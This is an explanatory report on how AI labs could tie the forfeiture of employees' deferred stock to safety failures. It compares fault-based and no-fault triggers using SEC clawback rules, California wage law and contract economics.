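# Fault-based and no-fault triggers for forfeiting AI lab employees' deferred pay

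## How AI lab staff are paid and what a forfeiture trigger is

Deferred pay is pay that an employer has awarded but that the employee receives, or becomes free to keep, only later. Banks defer part of their traders' bonuses, and listed companies defer much of their executives' pay. Technology companies defer pay for much of their staff by granting them stock that becomes theirs over several years. At the leading AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, this stock can now be worth many times an employee's salary. While it is still deferred, it is the part of an employee's pay that the company can most easily take back.

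A lab could use that fact to promote safety by writing into its stock awards that staff lose some of their deferred pay after a safety failure. A safety failure here means an event that the pay terms name in advance, such as serious harm from one of the lab's models or a breach of the lab's own safety rules. The lab would then have to decide what triggers the loss. It could take stock only from people who did something wrong, or from everyone the terms cover once the event has happened, including people who did their work well. There are positions between these, and the choice affects how carefully people work, whether they think the scheme is fair, and whether they take the job.

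### Vesting, malus and clawback

Labs grant stock mainly as options (rights to buy shares at a price fixed on the day of the grant) or as stock units (promises to deliver shares later). Stock vests when it becomes the employee's own under the terms of the award. A common schedule in the US technology industry runs for four years, with part of the award vesting every month or quarter after the first year. Until a part vests, the employee holds a conditional promise, and the usual condition is that she still works at the lab. In a letter to a departing employee, OpenAI (2024) stated that the employee's units would stop vesting on the last day of employment.

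Lab staff already face one kind of forfeiture that doesn't depend on fault. A researcher who resigns loses her unvested stock, however good her reasons. Unlike a safety failure, though, resigning is her own decision.

Malus means cancelling or cutting deferred pay before it vests or is paid. Clawback means making someone return pay they have already received. American documents often use "clawback" for both, although the two work very differently in practice. "Forfeiture" here covers either one, and a trigger is the event or finding that allows or requires it.

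Malus is much easier for a company to carry out than clawback. The company still controls the stock, so it cancels an entry in its records, and an employee who objects has to sue. With clawback, the company has to sue an employee who may have already spent the money or given it away. Tax makes clawback harder still. In the United States, stock units generally count as income when the employee receives the shares, so a researcher who received $1 million of stock may have kept little more than $600,000 after tax. If the lab demands the full million back, she must find the difference herself and then try to recover the tax from the government. Wage law can also make it harder to take back pay that an employee has already earned.

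A lock-up is an agreement not to sell shares for a set period after a company lists on a stock exchange. It is meant to prevent too many shares from being sold at once. The employee still owns the shares during the lock-up, so taking them would be clawback. It would be easier than most clawbacks because the shares would still be in an account.

### What the labs' staff hold

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, offers the clearest figures because it had to publish them when it listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that its employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average purchase price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other stock awards. New investors paid $83 a share, so an average option was worth about $80 on the day of the listing, and the options and awards together were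 worth nearly $250 billion. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) gives a total of $232 billion for roughly 5,300 employees, or about $44 million each.

That average doesn't represent the typical employee well, since people who joined early hold far more than the rest. Cameron cites one set of estimates in which up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million and 600 have more than $100 million. *Anthropic's IPO Creates About 5,100 Paper Millionaires* (International Business Times, 2026) gives the number above $100 million as "at least 400". By either count, most of these people's stock is worth far more than their salary. Cameron's totals do not separate vested from unvested awards, so malus could reach only an unknown part of them.

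SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns his AI company, xAI, whose staff now hold SpaceX stock awards. SpaceX's *Form S-8 Registration Statement* (2026) lists about 28.8 million stock units outstanding under two plans that came from xAI. At SpaceX's listing price of $135 a share, they were worth about $3.9 billion. In June 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was still preparing its own listing.

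### How sales and vesting shrink the sum at risk

Until a lab goes public, its staff cannot sell their shares on the stock market, and they may owe tax on the shares before they can turn them into cash. OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded by arranging sales themselves. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that early employees and investors at the two companies sold $14 billion of shares in the five years to June 2026. The total includes sales by investors, so people who quote it as money paid to staff overstate what staff received. OpenAI's employees received more than $9 billion over at least eight sales. Anthropic ran its first buyback in May 2025 and arranged another sale early in 2026.

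All of that money has been paid out, so a lab that discovered a safety failure today could no longer cancel any of it. The lab could only ask for the money back or sue, and only if the terms of the award allowed that.

A stock market listing lets employees sell vested shares sooner. International Business Times reported that eligible Anthropic employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings as soon as trading began, while vesting schedules and lock-ups held back the rest. Once a lock-up ends, employees of a listed lab can generally sell vested shares without waiting for the company to arrange a sale, except when insider-trading rules or company policy forbid it. The company can then easily withhold only the unvested stock, which vests on a schedule unrelated to how long an AI model takes to cause problems.

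This report uses a hypothetical lab researcher as a recurring example. She has $3 million of unvested stock and $1 million of other wealth. She is not especially rich by the standards of Anthropic after its listing, and she may well have joined recently. If she lost all her unvested stock, she would lose three quarters of what she has or expects to have, ignoring tax and changes in the share price.

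Suppose an employee's stock vests evenly over three years, at $250,000 a quarter. She helps to test a model that the lab releases six months from now, and the harm comes to light a year after the release. By then $1.5 million has vested, and she may have sold it. Malus, the cancellation of unvested pay, would apply only to the other $1.5 million. If the harm took three years to appear, none of this award would be left to cancel. New grants would add to her unvested stock, and labs do make them to keep people. But if she left for another company before the harm appeared, she would lose her unvested stock, and the lab would have nothing left to cancel. A lab that wanted to keep more pay at risk would have to lengthen vesting, or make staff hold vested shares for some years on terms that allow it to take them back.

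A bad enough safety failure would presumably also lower the company's share price. Everyone who holds the stock would then lose money, including careful employees, even without a forfeiture rule. If the price fell by 40%, the researcher's original $3 million would be worth $1.8 million, and any forfeiture would reduce that further.

### What the published terms cover

No AI lab has publicly announced that its staff will lose stock after a safety failure, and no one has published a detailed proposal for such a rule. Nobody at a lab has publicly argued for one version over another, so the arguments have to come mostly from other fields.

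Some lab pay terms are public. Anthropic filed its equity plans and severance terms with its prospectus in October 2026, among 33 exhibits that Rijo (2026) reviewed in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Rijo reports one clear forfeiture trigger, under which employees who go to work for a competitor lose a special class of voting stock. They lose no money, because these Class E shares carry votes on certain limited matters and no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The rule shows that Anthropic is willing to make something its staff hold depend on more than continued employment, but the condition concerns rivals, not safety.

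As a listed company, Anthropic must also have a policy for recovering executives' incentive pay after a restatement, which is a correction of accounts it has already published. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, requires this only for executive officers and accounting errors, so the policy need not cover a researcher whose model test went wrong.

### A scale of triggers

Suppose the researcher runs the pre-release test of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The model passes and the lab releases it, but it then gives a user serious help making one. Whether the researcher loses her stock depends on which trigger the lab wrote into the award. The table lists the triggers from narrowest to widest, each with a version of this story that would just meet it.

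| Trigger | What the lab has to establish | A case in which the researcher loses stock |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | She did wrong on purpose | She faked the test result |
| Recklessness | She knew of a serious risk and went ahead without good reason | She knew the test was broken and signed it off |
| Negligence | She took less care than a reasonable person in her role would have taken | She missed a flaw that a careful tester would have caught |
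| Responsibility for the area | She was in charge of the part of the lab's work that failed | She led the testing team and supervised it properly, but a member of the team made a mistake |
| Misconduct by someone else in the firm | Somebody at the lab did wrong | An engineer in another team secretly switched off a safety filter |
| The event alone | The harm happened | Everyone did their job, and the user found a method that nobody had foreseen |

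Intent, recklessness and negligence are fault-based triggers, because each requires a finding against the person who loses the pay. A trigger that requires only that the event happened is no-fault, and resembles strict liability, the legal rule that makes someone liable for harm however careful they were. A trigger based on a colleague's misconduct is harder to classify. It is no-fault for the employee who loses the pay, because her own conduct doesn't affect the outcome, but the lab still has to investigate and find that the colleague behaved badly.

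A broader trigger on this scale does not always cover everyone a narrower one does. A careless junior tester who is in charge of nothing would lose stock under a negligence trigger but keep it under a responsibility trigger. The reverse could easily be true for the head of the team. A lab that wanted to cover both people would need both triggers in its terms.

A responsibility trigger also requires the lab to know who was in charge, which can be hard to establish at an AI lab. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how an internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, while the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. A separate Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. If a released model does harm, the person responsible might be the chief executive who approved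 it, the advisers who found the risk acceptable, or the researcher whose test they relied on. Anthropic's position is even less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the company's prospectus to defer to the board on such decisions. A responsibility trigger would work only if the lab named the responsible people before anything went wrong.

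A no-fault trigger can also lead to disputes. Someone has to decide whether the harm was serious enough to count, and whether the model caused it or the user would have caused it without the model's help. These questions are about the event rather than anyone's conduct, so they may be less bitter to argue over, but the answers can still determine whether an employee forfeits $3 million.

### Whether the loss is automatic

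Whether a trigger requires fault is a separate question from whether forfeiture then follows automatically or only if somebody decides on it. A lab could make forfeiture automatic or discretionary under either a fault-based or a no-fault trigger. The two questions are easy to confuse because "no-fault" can sound as though it means "automatic".

A no-fault trigger can be automatic or discretionary. An automatic one might cancel 20% of every covered employee's unvested stock after a defined event. The researcher would lose $600,000, and nobody would have discretion to change that. A discretionary one might let a committee of the board cancel as much of anyone's unvested stock as it thinks right after the same event. The researcher could lose all $3 million or nothing. Before deciding, the committee would very probably look at how she had behaved. If it regularly spared careful people, the lab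 would have something close to a fault-based rule, but without the definitions and standard of proof that a written one would contain.

Fault-based triggers can also be mandatory or discretionary. The terms might require a researcher found reckless to forfeit all her unvested stock, or they might let the committee decide whether to act on the finding. A committee that never wants to lose a valuable researcher can leave a discretionary rule unused for years, however strict the wording.

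Many American stock plans already let the plan's administrator, usually a board committee, add recovery terms to an award, or bind employees to any clawback policy the company adopts later. A lab with such a plan might be able to introduce a safety trigger without reopening every contract, but its staff would have accepted stock without knowing what could make them forfeit it.

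## What US law requires: misconduct, no-fault recovery and wage protection

Congress has passed two laws that make executives return pay after their company corrects its accounts. The 2002 law applies only if there was misconduct, while the 2010 law applies even without it. Both concern accounting errors and senior officers, but they are useful to a lab writing its own trigger because regulators and judges have had to work out who pays, how much, and from what date. California's wage law matters more directly to ordinary staff. It limits what employers can take back from employees, and Anthropic and OpenAI are both headquartered in San Francisco.

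### Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 304 applies when a company must restate its accounts because misconduct led to a serious breach of financial reporting rules. The chief executive and chief financial officer must then repay any bonus, other incentive pay or stock-based pay they received in the twelve months after the company first published the faulty accounts, along with any profit they made from selling its shares in those months.

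The officer may have to repay much more than he gained from the error. Suppose a chief executive received a $1 million bonus in those twelve months and made $4 million by selling shares. Section 304 could require him to repay the whole $5 million, even if correct accounts would have cut his bonus by only $200,000.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces section 304 and may exempt people from it. Courts have refused to let shareholders sue under section 304, so an officer's risk of having to repay depends heavily on whether the SEC chooses to bring a case.

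Congress required "misconduct" but did not specify whose. Officers argued that it had to be their own. The SEC disagreed, and in 2009 it sued Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, for more than $4 million without accusing him of any part in the fraud there. Jenkins settled for $2.8 million in 2011, which left the legal question open.

In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the SEC can demand repayment from a company's chief executive and finance chief even when the misconduct was not theirs. Peter Jensen and Thomas Tekulve had held those posts at Basin Water, a water-treatment company that restated its accounts. A trial judge had ruled in their favour, and the appeals court set that ruling aside. It read "misconduct" to mean the company's failure to follow the reporting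 rules, so it is enough that someone acting for the company misbehaved. *Ninth Circuit Issues SOX Opinion*, a note by the law firm Davis Polk, points out that the SEC had already taken this position in settlements, but no appeals court had endorsed it.

So section 304, at least in the Ninth Circuit, makes people lose pay for someone else's misconduct in the firm. Suppose a lab copied it for safety failures, and an engineer secretly switched off a safety filter. The chief executive and finance chief would lose a year of bonuses and stock awards, however well they had supervised the engineer. The researcher who tested the model would lose nothing. The lab would also have to prove that the engineer had committed misconduct, and it could argue for a long time about whether mere carelessness counts, because Congress did not define the word.

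### Rule 10D-1

Section 954 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the SEC to make stock exchanges refuse to list any company without a policy for recovering executives' pay after a restatement, whether or not there was misconduct. The SEC did not adopt the details until October 2022, as Rule 10D-1, which it explains in *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022). The two main American exchanges then wrote their own standards. According to Grant Thornton's *Clawback of Executive Compensation Final Rule Adopted*, those standards took effect on October 2, 2023, and listed companies had until December 1, 2023 to adopt a policy.

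A company must recover pay when it has to restate its accounts because it seriously broke a reporting requirement. The rule covers two kinds of restatement. A "Big R" restatement corrects an error large enough to have misled readers of the old accounts. A "little r" restatement corrects an error that was too small for that, but would make the current year's accounts badly wrong if the company left it alone or corrected it all in that year. Suppose a company overstates its profit by $4 million a year for five years, and $4 million is too small to mislead readers in any one year. Deducting the whole $20 million from this year's profit would make that figure misleading, so the company has to correct the earlier years.

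The date also matters, because it determines which years of pay the company must examine. It is the date when the board, or an officer with authority to decide, concludes or reasonably should have concluded that the company must restate. A court or regulator can also set the date by ordering a restatement. Because of the "reasonably should have" test, a board can't help its executives by putting off the decision. A lab would need a similar rule, because otherwise it could wait for another quarter's stock to vest before declaring a safety failure.

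The rule covers current and former executive officers. They include the president, the chief financial and accounting officers, any vice-president who runs a principal business unit, division or function, and anyone else who makes significant policy for the company. An executive at a subsidiary counts if he makes policy for the parent. xAI's head of research could therefore fall under SpaceX's policy, but only if his decisions shaped SpaceX as a whole. A lab's head of safety might well qualify as the person in charge of a principal function, but a researcher who runs one of his tests would not.

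The SEC acknowledged that officers may lose pay under the rule even if they played no direct part in the accounting error and did nothing to set the tone at the top of the company. It regarded that result as consistent with what Congress wanted.

The rule covers pay received in the three full financial years before the date on which the company had to restate. Pay counts as received in the year the company met the financial target, even if the company pays it later. A deferred bonus can therefore fall within the rule before the executive has received any of the money, in which case the company can cancel the bonus instead of asking for money back.

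The rule applies only to pay that an officer receives while the company is listed. Anthropic listed in November 2026, so it does not have to recover bonuses its officers received before then.

Only incentive pay is at risk, which means pay that depends at least partly on a financial measure such as revenue, profit or the share price. Examples include a bonus for raising revenue by 30% and stock that vests only if the share price reaches $100. Salary isn't incentive pay, and neither is stock that vests simply because the employee stays for four years.

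The executive returns the difference between what he received and what he would have received on the corrected figures. Suppose his bonus is 0.2% of earnings and the company first reports earnings of $500 million, so he receives $1 million. If the company later corrects its earnings to $400 million, his bonus should have been $800,000, and he must return $200,000. He owes the same amount whether the error came from fraud by the finance chief or a junior accountant's typing mistake.

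The company works out the amount before tax, so an executive who paid 40% tax on the extra $200,000 still owes all of it.

When pay depends on the share price, the company has to estimate how much was overpaid, because nobody can know exactly what the price would have been if the accounts had been right. Suppose 10,000 shares vest when the price reaches $100, and it reaches $102. If the company estimates that correct accounts would have produced a price of $95, the executive should have received none of those shares. If it estimates $101, he keeps them all. Economists could easily disagree by that much. The rule requires only a reasonable estimate and a record of how the company reached it.

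A company can forgo recovery in only three situations, and its independent directors must agree that recovery is impracticable. It may do so if paying outsiders to enforce the policy would cost more than it would recover, but it must first make and document a reasonable attempt. A foreign company may do so if recovery would break a law that its home country had before the SEC published the rule, and it needs a lawyer's opinion to that effect. The last exception protects certain tax-favoured retirement plans that are open to employees generally. Directors can't excuse an officer because he is valuable or because he had no way of knowing about the error.

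**The ban on indemnity.** The company may not reimburse an executive for pay it recovers from him. He can insure himself against the loss, but the company can't pay the premiums. Without this ban, a board could take back $200,000 and then return it to him. A lab with a safety trigger would face a less obvious version of this problem. Labs regularly grant new stock to people they want to keep, and a generous grant to the researcher a few months after she forfeits $600,000 would have the same effect as reimbursing her.

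A company that doesn't adopt and follow the policy faces delisting. Companies must also file the policy publicly and report how much they have recovered after a restatement. If a top executive still owes money after 180 days, the company must disclose how much.

Mayer Brown (2022), a law firm's summary of the rule, describes recovery as "no-fault". Rule 10D-1 is a no-fault trigger with almost no discretion. It shows that American companies can run such a trigger, but it applies to a precisely defined event and a small group of highly paid people, and the amount recovered is mostly a matter of arithmetic. A safety trigger for several thousand employees would have none of these features unless the lab built them in.

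### Why the rule would not reach a lab's researchers

The researcher with $3 million of unvested stock could lose none of it under Rule 10D-1. She isn't an executive officer, and Congress meant to cover only "a very limited number of employees", according to a Senate report quoted by the SEC. If the lab promoted her to vice-president in charge of all safety testing, it could classify her as an executive officer, but the rule still wouldn't apply to her stock because it vests with time alone.

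A safety failure would not normally lead to a restatement either. Suppose the lab's model helps someone make a biological weapon and the lab has to pay $5 billion in damages. The lab would usually record that loss in its accounts for the year the loss became likely. Its earlier accounts would still be correct, because the loss had not yet arisen. The lab would restate them only if it had left out something that belonged there, such as a large legal claim it already knew about. Even then, it would recover only the part of its executives' bonuses that depended on the mistake.

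Some commenters wanted a wider rule, including the AFL-CIO (the largest American union federation) and Americans for Financial Reform (a campaign group). They noted that companies were issuing fewer formal restatements and asked the SEC for recovery after executive misconduct that leads to no restatement. One commenter proposed triggers for unethical conduct. The SEC kept to restatements. If it had accepted the wider rule, listed companies would now have a fault-based trigger as well as the no-fault one, and the fault-based trigger might have covered a chief executive who knowingly hid a dangerous test result.

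The SEC allows companies to go beyond its minimum requirements. Federal securities law therefore lets a listed lab extend its policy to safety failures, ordinary staff and time-vested stock, but it provides no model for any of those additions.

### Why the SEC does not call recovery a punishment

The SEC justifies ignoring fault by arguing that the executive would never have received the extra $200,000 if the company had done its accounts properly, so he has no claim to it even if he is innocent. The Senate report also called it unfair to shareholders to let executives keep pay awarded by mistake.

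This reasoning fits how the rule calculates the amount. An executive who committed fraud and one who knew nothing both return the same $200,000 and keep the $800,000 that the correct figures support. Section 304 is harder to describe this way because it can take a whole bonus and the profit from share sales, including money the officer would have received anyway.

The SEC also expects the rule to make executives take more care to prevent honest errors and to reduce what they could gain by manipulating the accounts. But it presents these effects as additional benefits, and its main reason for the rule does not depend on them.

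A lab could not use that reason for ordinary stock awards. The researcher received her stock for working at the lab, and no corrected figure would show that she should have received 20% less. To take that 20% without showing that she was at fault, the lab would need a different argument or would have to make part of the award depend on safety from the start.

### Whether the rule is wider than the law

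Some of the SEC's critics accept no-fault recovery but think the agency went beyond what Congress authorised. Their best point concerns little r restatements. Congress wrote of a restatement "due to the material noncompliance" of the company, but in a little r restatement the error was, by definition, not material to the accounts the company had published, so it's hard to see what material noncompliance there was when the executive received his bonus. The SEC's 2015 proposal covered only errors that were material to the earlier accounts, and many people who later commented on the wider version asked the agency to keep that limit.

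The SEC worried that companies would avoid recovery by describing serious errors as minor ones. It cited research and press reports suggesting that some were already making doubtful judgments about which errors were material. That is a good practical reason to cover both kinds of restatement, but it doesn't show that Congress meant to cover both. A stronger argument is that a little r restatement also prevents a material error in the current year's accounts, and Congress did not specify which year's accounts had to be wrong.

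The SEC's inclusion of share price is similarly disputed. Under the statute, a company recovers pay "based on the erroneous data", and a share price is not part of a company's accounts. The SEC included it because Congress had expressly mentioned stock options, from which the SEC inferred that Congress wanted to cover all incentive pay that financial reporting might affect. The SEC has the stronger argument on which officers the rule covers. Congress named only two officers in section 304, so it knew how to write a narrow rule, but in 2010 it wrote "executive officers".

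Two Republican senators, Pat Toomey and Richard Shelby, argued in 2022 that the SEC had asked the public about major changes without updating its analysis of costs and benefits. The SEC replied that it had explained the changes, and that its staff had since published an analysis of their costs. Two of its five commissioners voted against the final rule. A court challenge would probably have a better chance now than it did then, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

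A successful challenge might exclude little r restatements or pay tied to the share price, but it would not restore a misconduct requirement. Congress left that requirement out of section 954 itself, and the Senate report stated that recovery does not require a ruling on misconduct.

### The 2025 roundtable and the 2026 proposal

The SEC revisited executive pay at a public roundtable on June 26, 2025. Several commissioners questioned whether the disclosure rules had become too complicated, and Mayer Brown's *SEC Sends Three Rulemaking Proposals for OIRA Review* (2026) lists clawback requirements among the areas they might reconsider. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) reports that companies and their advisers complained mainly of burden and complexity, while investors were more supportive of the existing rules but found the disclosures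 repetitive. Some letters to the SEC asked it to simplify or abolish clawback disclosures, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*.

On November 13, 2026, the SEC proposed a large revision of its disclosure rules in *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026). Although clawbacks were among the complaints, executives would owe the same money after a restatement as they do now. The proposal's section on clawbacks concerns what companies disclose about recovering pay, and Rule 10D-1, the no-fault recovery rule, is not on the release's list of every rule the SEC wants to amend.

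Companies now publish detailed pay figures for about five "named executive officers", and the SEC (2026) wants to reduce that to two in most cases, the chief executive and the finance chief. This change would not narrow who is subject to pay recovery, because Rule 10D-1 has its own, wider definition of an executive officer. That definition refers to a different disclosure item, which is not on the SEC's list of amendments. A lab's research chief could still have to return part of a bonus, though outsiders might learn less about what he earned.

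The proposal is not yet law. The public has 60 days to comment after it appears in the Federal Register. Morrison Foerster calculates that if the SEC adopted the changes in 2027, most companies could start using them in 2028 and would have to use them in 2029. The SEC could narrow Rule 10D-1 in a separate proceeding, but only Congress can repeal the requirement to have a recovery policy.

### California wage law and ordinary staff

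State wage law protects employees who aren't executive officers. Under California's Labor Code, an employer may not take back wages it has paid. When an employee leaves, it must promptly pay her everything she has earned, and the two cannot agree to waive these protections.

California's wage orders, which are regulations for particular industries and occupations, also require fault. An employer may not cut an employee's wages, or make her reimburse it, for a cash shortage, a breakage or lost equipment unless she caused the loss by a dishonest or wilful act or by gross negligence. Gross negligence is an extreme departure from ordinary care. A cashier who gives the wrong change by mistake keeps her full pay, and so does one whose colleague stole from the till. On the scale of triggers for AI labs, this standard would fall somewhere between recklessness and ordinary negligence.

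This part of the wage orders would rarely apply to the researcher directly, because it exempts most well-paid professionals. It was written with cash shortages and breakages in mind, but California judges have applied the same idea more widely. In *Hudgins v. Neiman Marcus* (1995), a department store had paid its sales staff commission on goods that customers later returned. When it couldn't tell who had sold an item, it took a share of the lost commission from everyone in that part of the store. A state appeals court held this unlawful. The store had made honest employees pay for losses that they might have had nothing to do with. A lab would be doing something similar if it made all its staff return vested stock after one team's mistake.

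Employers have more freedom over pay that staff have not yet earned. In 2007 California's highest court upheld a bonus plan at Ralphs, a supermarket chain, that tied each store's bonuses to its profits. Theft, breakages and injury claims reduced those profits and therefore the bonuses, even for workers who had caused none of them. By a narrow majority, the judges held that Ralphs had not taken any pay away from workers, because it had promised them a share of whatever profit remained and had paid it.

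The Supreme Court of California also dealt with unvested stock, in *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc* (2009). David Schachter was a stockbroker at Smith Barney, which later became part of Citigroup. Staff could choose to take between 5% and 25% of their pay as company stock, at a 25% discount. The stock vested after two years. Anyone who resigned or was fired for cause before then forfeited both the stock and the pay they had given up to get it. Schachter chose 5%, received 82 shares, and resigned in March 1996, before any had vested. He accepted that he had lost the shares but sued to recover the pay.

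Schachter lost. The judges agreed that restricted stock is a form of wages, but he had agreed to receive part of his pay on condition that he stayed for two years. He resigned before then, so he had not earned that part and Citigroup owed him nothing. More generally, the judges held that an employee earns incentive pay only once she has met the conditions attached to it.

*Schachter* gives a lab good reason to prefer malus. The lab could grant stock that vests only if the researcher still works there and no defined safety failure has occurred. If a failure happened, the lab could argue that she had never earned the unvested part, whether or not she was at fault. The Ralphs decision also supports this argument, because the workers in that case lost bonuses through events they didn't control.

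Neither case fully settles whether a lab can cancel deferred pay when the employee is not at fault. Schachter chose to resign, and Citigroup would have returned the pay he gave up, without interest, if he had lost his job through no fault of his own. The judges did not have to consider an employee who stays, works carefully and loses most of her wealth because of a stranger's crime. The Ralphs bonuses came on top of ordinary wages, and a court might treat this employee's $3 million of stock differently because it was the main reason she took the job. Courts would probably enforce a no-fault malus clause if the lab wrote it into the award from the beginning, but this is not guaranteed.

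Clawback from ordinary staff is much riskier. Once the lab has delivered vested stock, the researcher has met the conditions and can argue that the stock counts as wages her employer may not take back. A lab might try to prevent this by stating in the award that she doesn't fully earn the shares until three years after vesting. A judge would then have to decide whether that condition was real or a way around the Labor Code, especially if she had already been free to sell the shares.

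In *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999), an employee made more than $900,000 from stock options and then joined a competitor. The Ninth Circuit let IBM enforce terms requiring him to give the profit back, partly because it thought options were not wages under California law. Much of what Anthropic's staff hold is options, so that reading could matter a great deal. But California courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of state law. They have since accepted in *Schachter* that restricted stock is wages, which makes it less certain that they would treat options differently.

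The Labor Code protects executives less than it protects the researcher. It lets an employer withhold wages when federal law requires it to, and a listed company has a good argument that Rule 10D-1 does. No federal law requires a lab to take employees' stock after a safety failure, so the lab would have to rely on the terms its employees accepted, and it could not use those terms to recover wages they had already earned.

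The Supreme Court of California noted in *Schachter* that an employer can generally change the terms of future work if doing so does not break a contract, and that an employee who stays on after notice has accepted the new terms. A lab could therefore fairly easily attach a safety trigger to next year's grants to existing staff. For stock it has already granted, it would need either the employee's agreement or a clause in the original award that allows the change. The lab also could not easily avoid California's rules by choosing another state's law in the award, because employees who live and work in California can usually cancel such a clause unless their own lawyer helped negotiate it.

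## The case for requiring personal fault

US law would probably let a lab cancel unvested stock whether or not the employee was at fault, so the lab has to choose a trigger on other grounds. The best argument for requiring fault comes from the economics of contracts.

### What an accident reveals about an employee

An employer usually can't see how carefully someone works, only the results, which depend partly on care and partly on luck. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out how pay should depend on results when the employee dislikes risk. His answer, which economists call the informativeness principle, is that pay should depend on an event only so far as the event is evidence of what the employee did. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes it as widely believed to be the most robust result in this branch of economics.

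Suppose a researcher tests a model before its release. If she tests it carefully, the chance of serious harm is 2%, and if she is careless, it is 6%. Harm is three times as likely after a careless test, so when it happens the lab has some reason to suspect her, and the prospect of losing stock gives her a reason to take care. But for an engineer who maintains the lab's billing system, the chance of harm is the same however he works. Taking his stock after a disaster would do nothing to prevent the next one and would make his pay riskier, so he would want higher pay in return.

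Holmström's condition for the best pay scheme, when the employer itself doesn't mind risk, is:

1 / U′(s) = λ + μ × (fₐ / f)

Here s is what the employee receives after a given outcome, and U′(s) is the value to her of one more dollar, which falls as she gets richer. λ is a constant set high enough that she accepts the job, and μ is positive and larger when care is harder to motivate. f is the probability of the outcome, and fₐ is how much that probability changes as she takes more care. If care makes an outcome less likely, fₐ/f is negative and she should receive less after that outcome.

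With only two levels of care, the fraction is the change in an outcome's probability due to care, divided by its probability with care. The researcher's care lowers the probability of harm from 6% to 2%, so her fraction is (2 − 6) / 2, or −2, after harm and about +0.04 after a release without harm. The best scheme therefore cuts her pay sharply after harm and adds very little otherwise. The billing engineer's fraction is always zero, so his pay should not depend on the release.

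The lab can do better still by finding out what caused the harm. Suppose there is a 1% chance that thieves steal the model and do harm with it, and no test could prevent this. The remaining risk is misuse that her test ought to catch, which has a 1% chance of happening if she is careful and a 5% chance if she isn't. The fraction is then zero for theft and −4 for misuse, so she should keep all her stock after a theft and lose more of it after misuse. In Holmström's own example, a repairman's machine sometimes breaks because of a part he can't control, and he should receive more when an inspection shows that this part failed.

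People who favour a fault requirement can also argue that if the lab could see everything the researcher did, it could penalise bad work directly, and the harm would add no information. Holmström accepts this but says complete monitoring is usually impossible or far too expensive.

That qualification is a serious problem for a strict fault rule. Suppose the lab investigates after misuse, and its investigators never blame a careful tester but detect only half of the careless ones. If the chance of misuse followed by a clean report is 1% for a careful tester and 2.5% for a careless one, the misuse is still evidence of carelessness even after the investigators clear her. Under the principle that protects the billing engineer, the lab would therefore take some stock from a tester whom nobody has shown to be at fault. The principle supports a strict fault rule only if investigations uncover nearly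 all carelessness.

Holmström also used the principle to explain why accident insurance has a deductible, the part of a loss that the insured person pays herself. The insurer can't see how carefully she drives, so she pays something after any accident. If her care affects whether she has an accident but not how bad it is, a fixed sum is enough. A lab that wanted everyone on the testing team to lose a fixed amount after any serious misuse could cite the same paper.

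A supporter of fault might reply, correctly, that lab staff already pay a kind of deductible, because a bad enough disaster would lower the value of their shares. But a billing engineer would lose the same percentage of his stock's value as a researcher, so the loss is badly matched to what each could have prevented.

The stronger reply is that a disaster carries too little information about most employees to justify penalising them. Holmström proved that any informative signal has some value if it costs nothing to collect and use, but not that the value is large. At a lab with several thousand staff, a disaster reveals almost nothing about how carefully most of them worked, so the lab would lose very little by exempting them from forfeiture. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb find that a more precise measure of performance can weaken the incentive to work hard, and that the gains from precision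 can shrink towards zero, which might justify letting pay depend on luck. Their result weakens the case for long and expensive investigations, but it does not justify taking stock from a billing engineer who had no part in the disaster.

### A rule that staff can follow

Under a fault-based trigger, staff also know how to keep their stock. The lab can instruct the researcher to run the agreed tests, record every failed run, report results she can't explain and refuse to sign off a test she knows is broken. If she does all this and the model still causes harm, she keeps her $3 million. She therefore has a reason to follow the procedure and to keep records showing that she did, and those records help the lab work out what went wrong. If harm alone triggered forfeiture, she would lose the stock whatever her records showed.

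A fault rule also makes it safer for careful people to report bad news. Suppose a tester discovers, a month after a release, that her test had a flaw nobody could reasonably have spotted. Under a fault rule, she can tell the lab without risking her stock, provided she trusts its investigators. Under a no-fault trigger, her report might establish that a safety failure has happened, which could cost her whole team money. But a fault rule gives a careless tester a strong reason to hide a mistake, because her report would be evidence against her. A lab could partly address this by reducing the forfeiture for people who report promptly.

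### The Justice Department's pilot

Many large American companies let their boards recover pay for misconduct, which goes beyond what Rule 10D-1 requires, and federal prosecutors have encouraged this. *The Criminal Division's Pilot Program Regarding Compensation Incentives and Clawbacks* (Department of Justice, 2023) set up a three-year program starting March 15, 2023. Every company that settled a criminal case with the Criminal Division had to build legal compliance into its bonus system, and it could reduce its fine by taking pay from the people responsible.

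Suppose a company faces a $100 million fine and tries to take back $4 million from culpable staff. It pays $96 million at first. If it recovers the $4 million, it keeps that money and owes nothing more. If it tries in good faith but recovers nothing, prosecutors may excuse up to a quarter of the $4 million, so it pays at least $3 million more.

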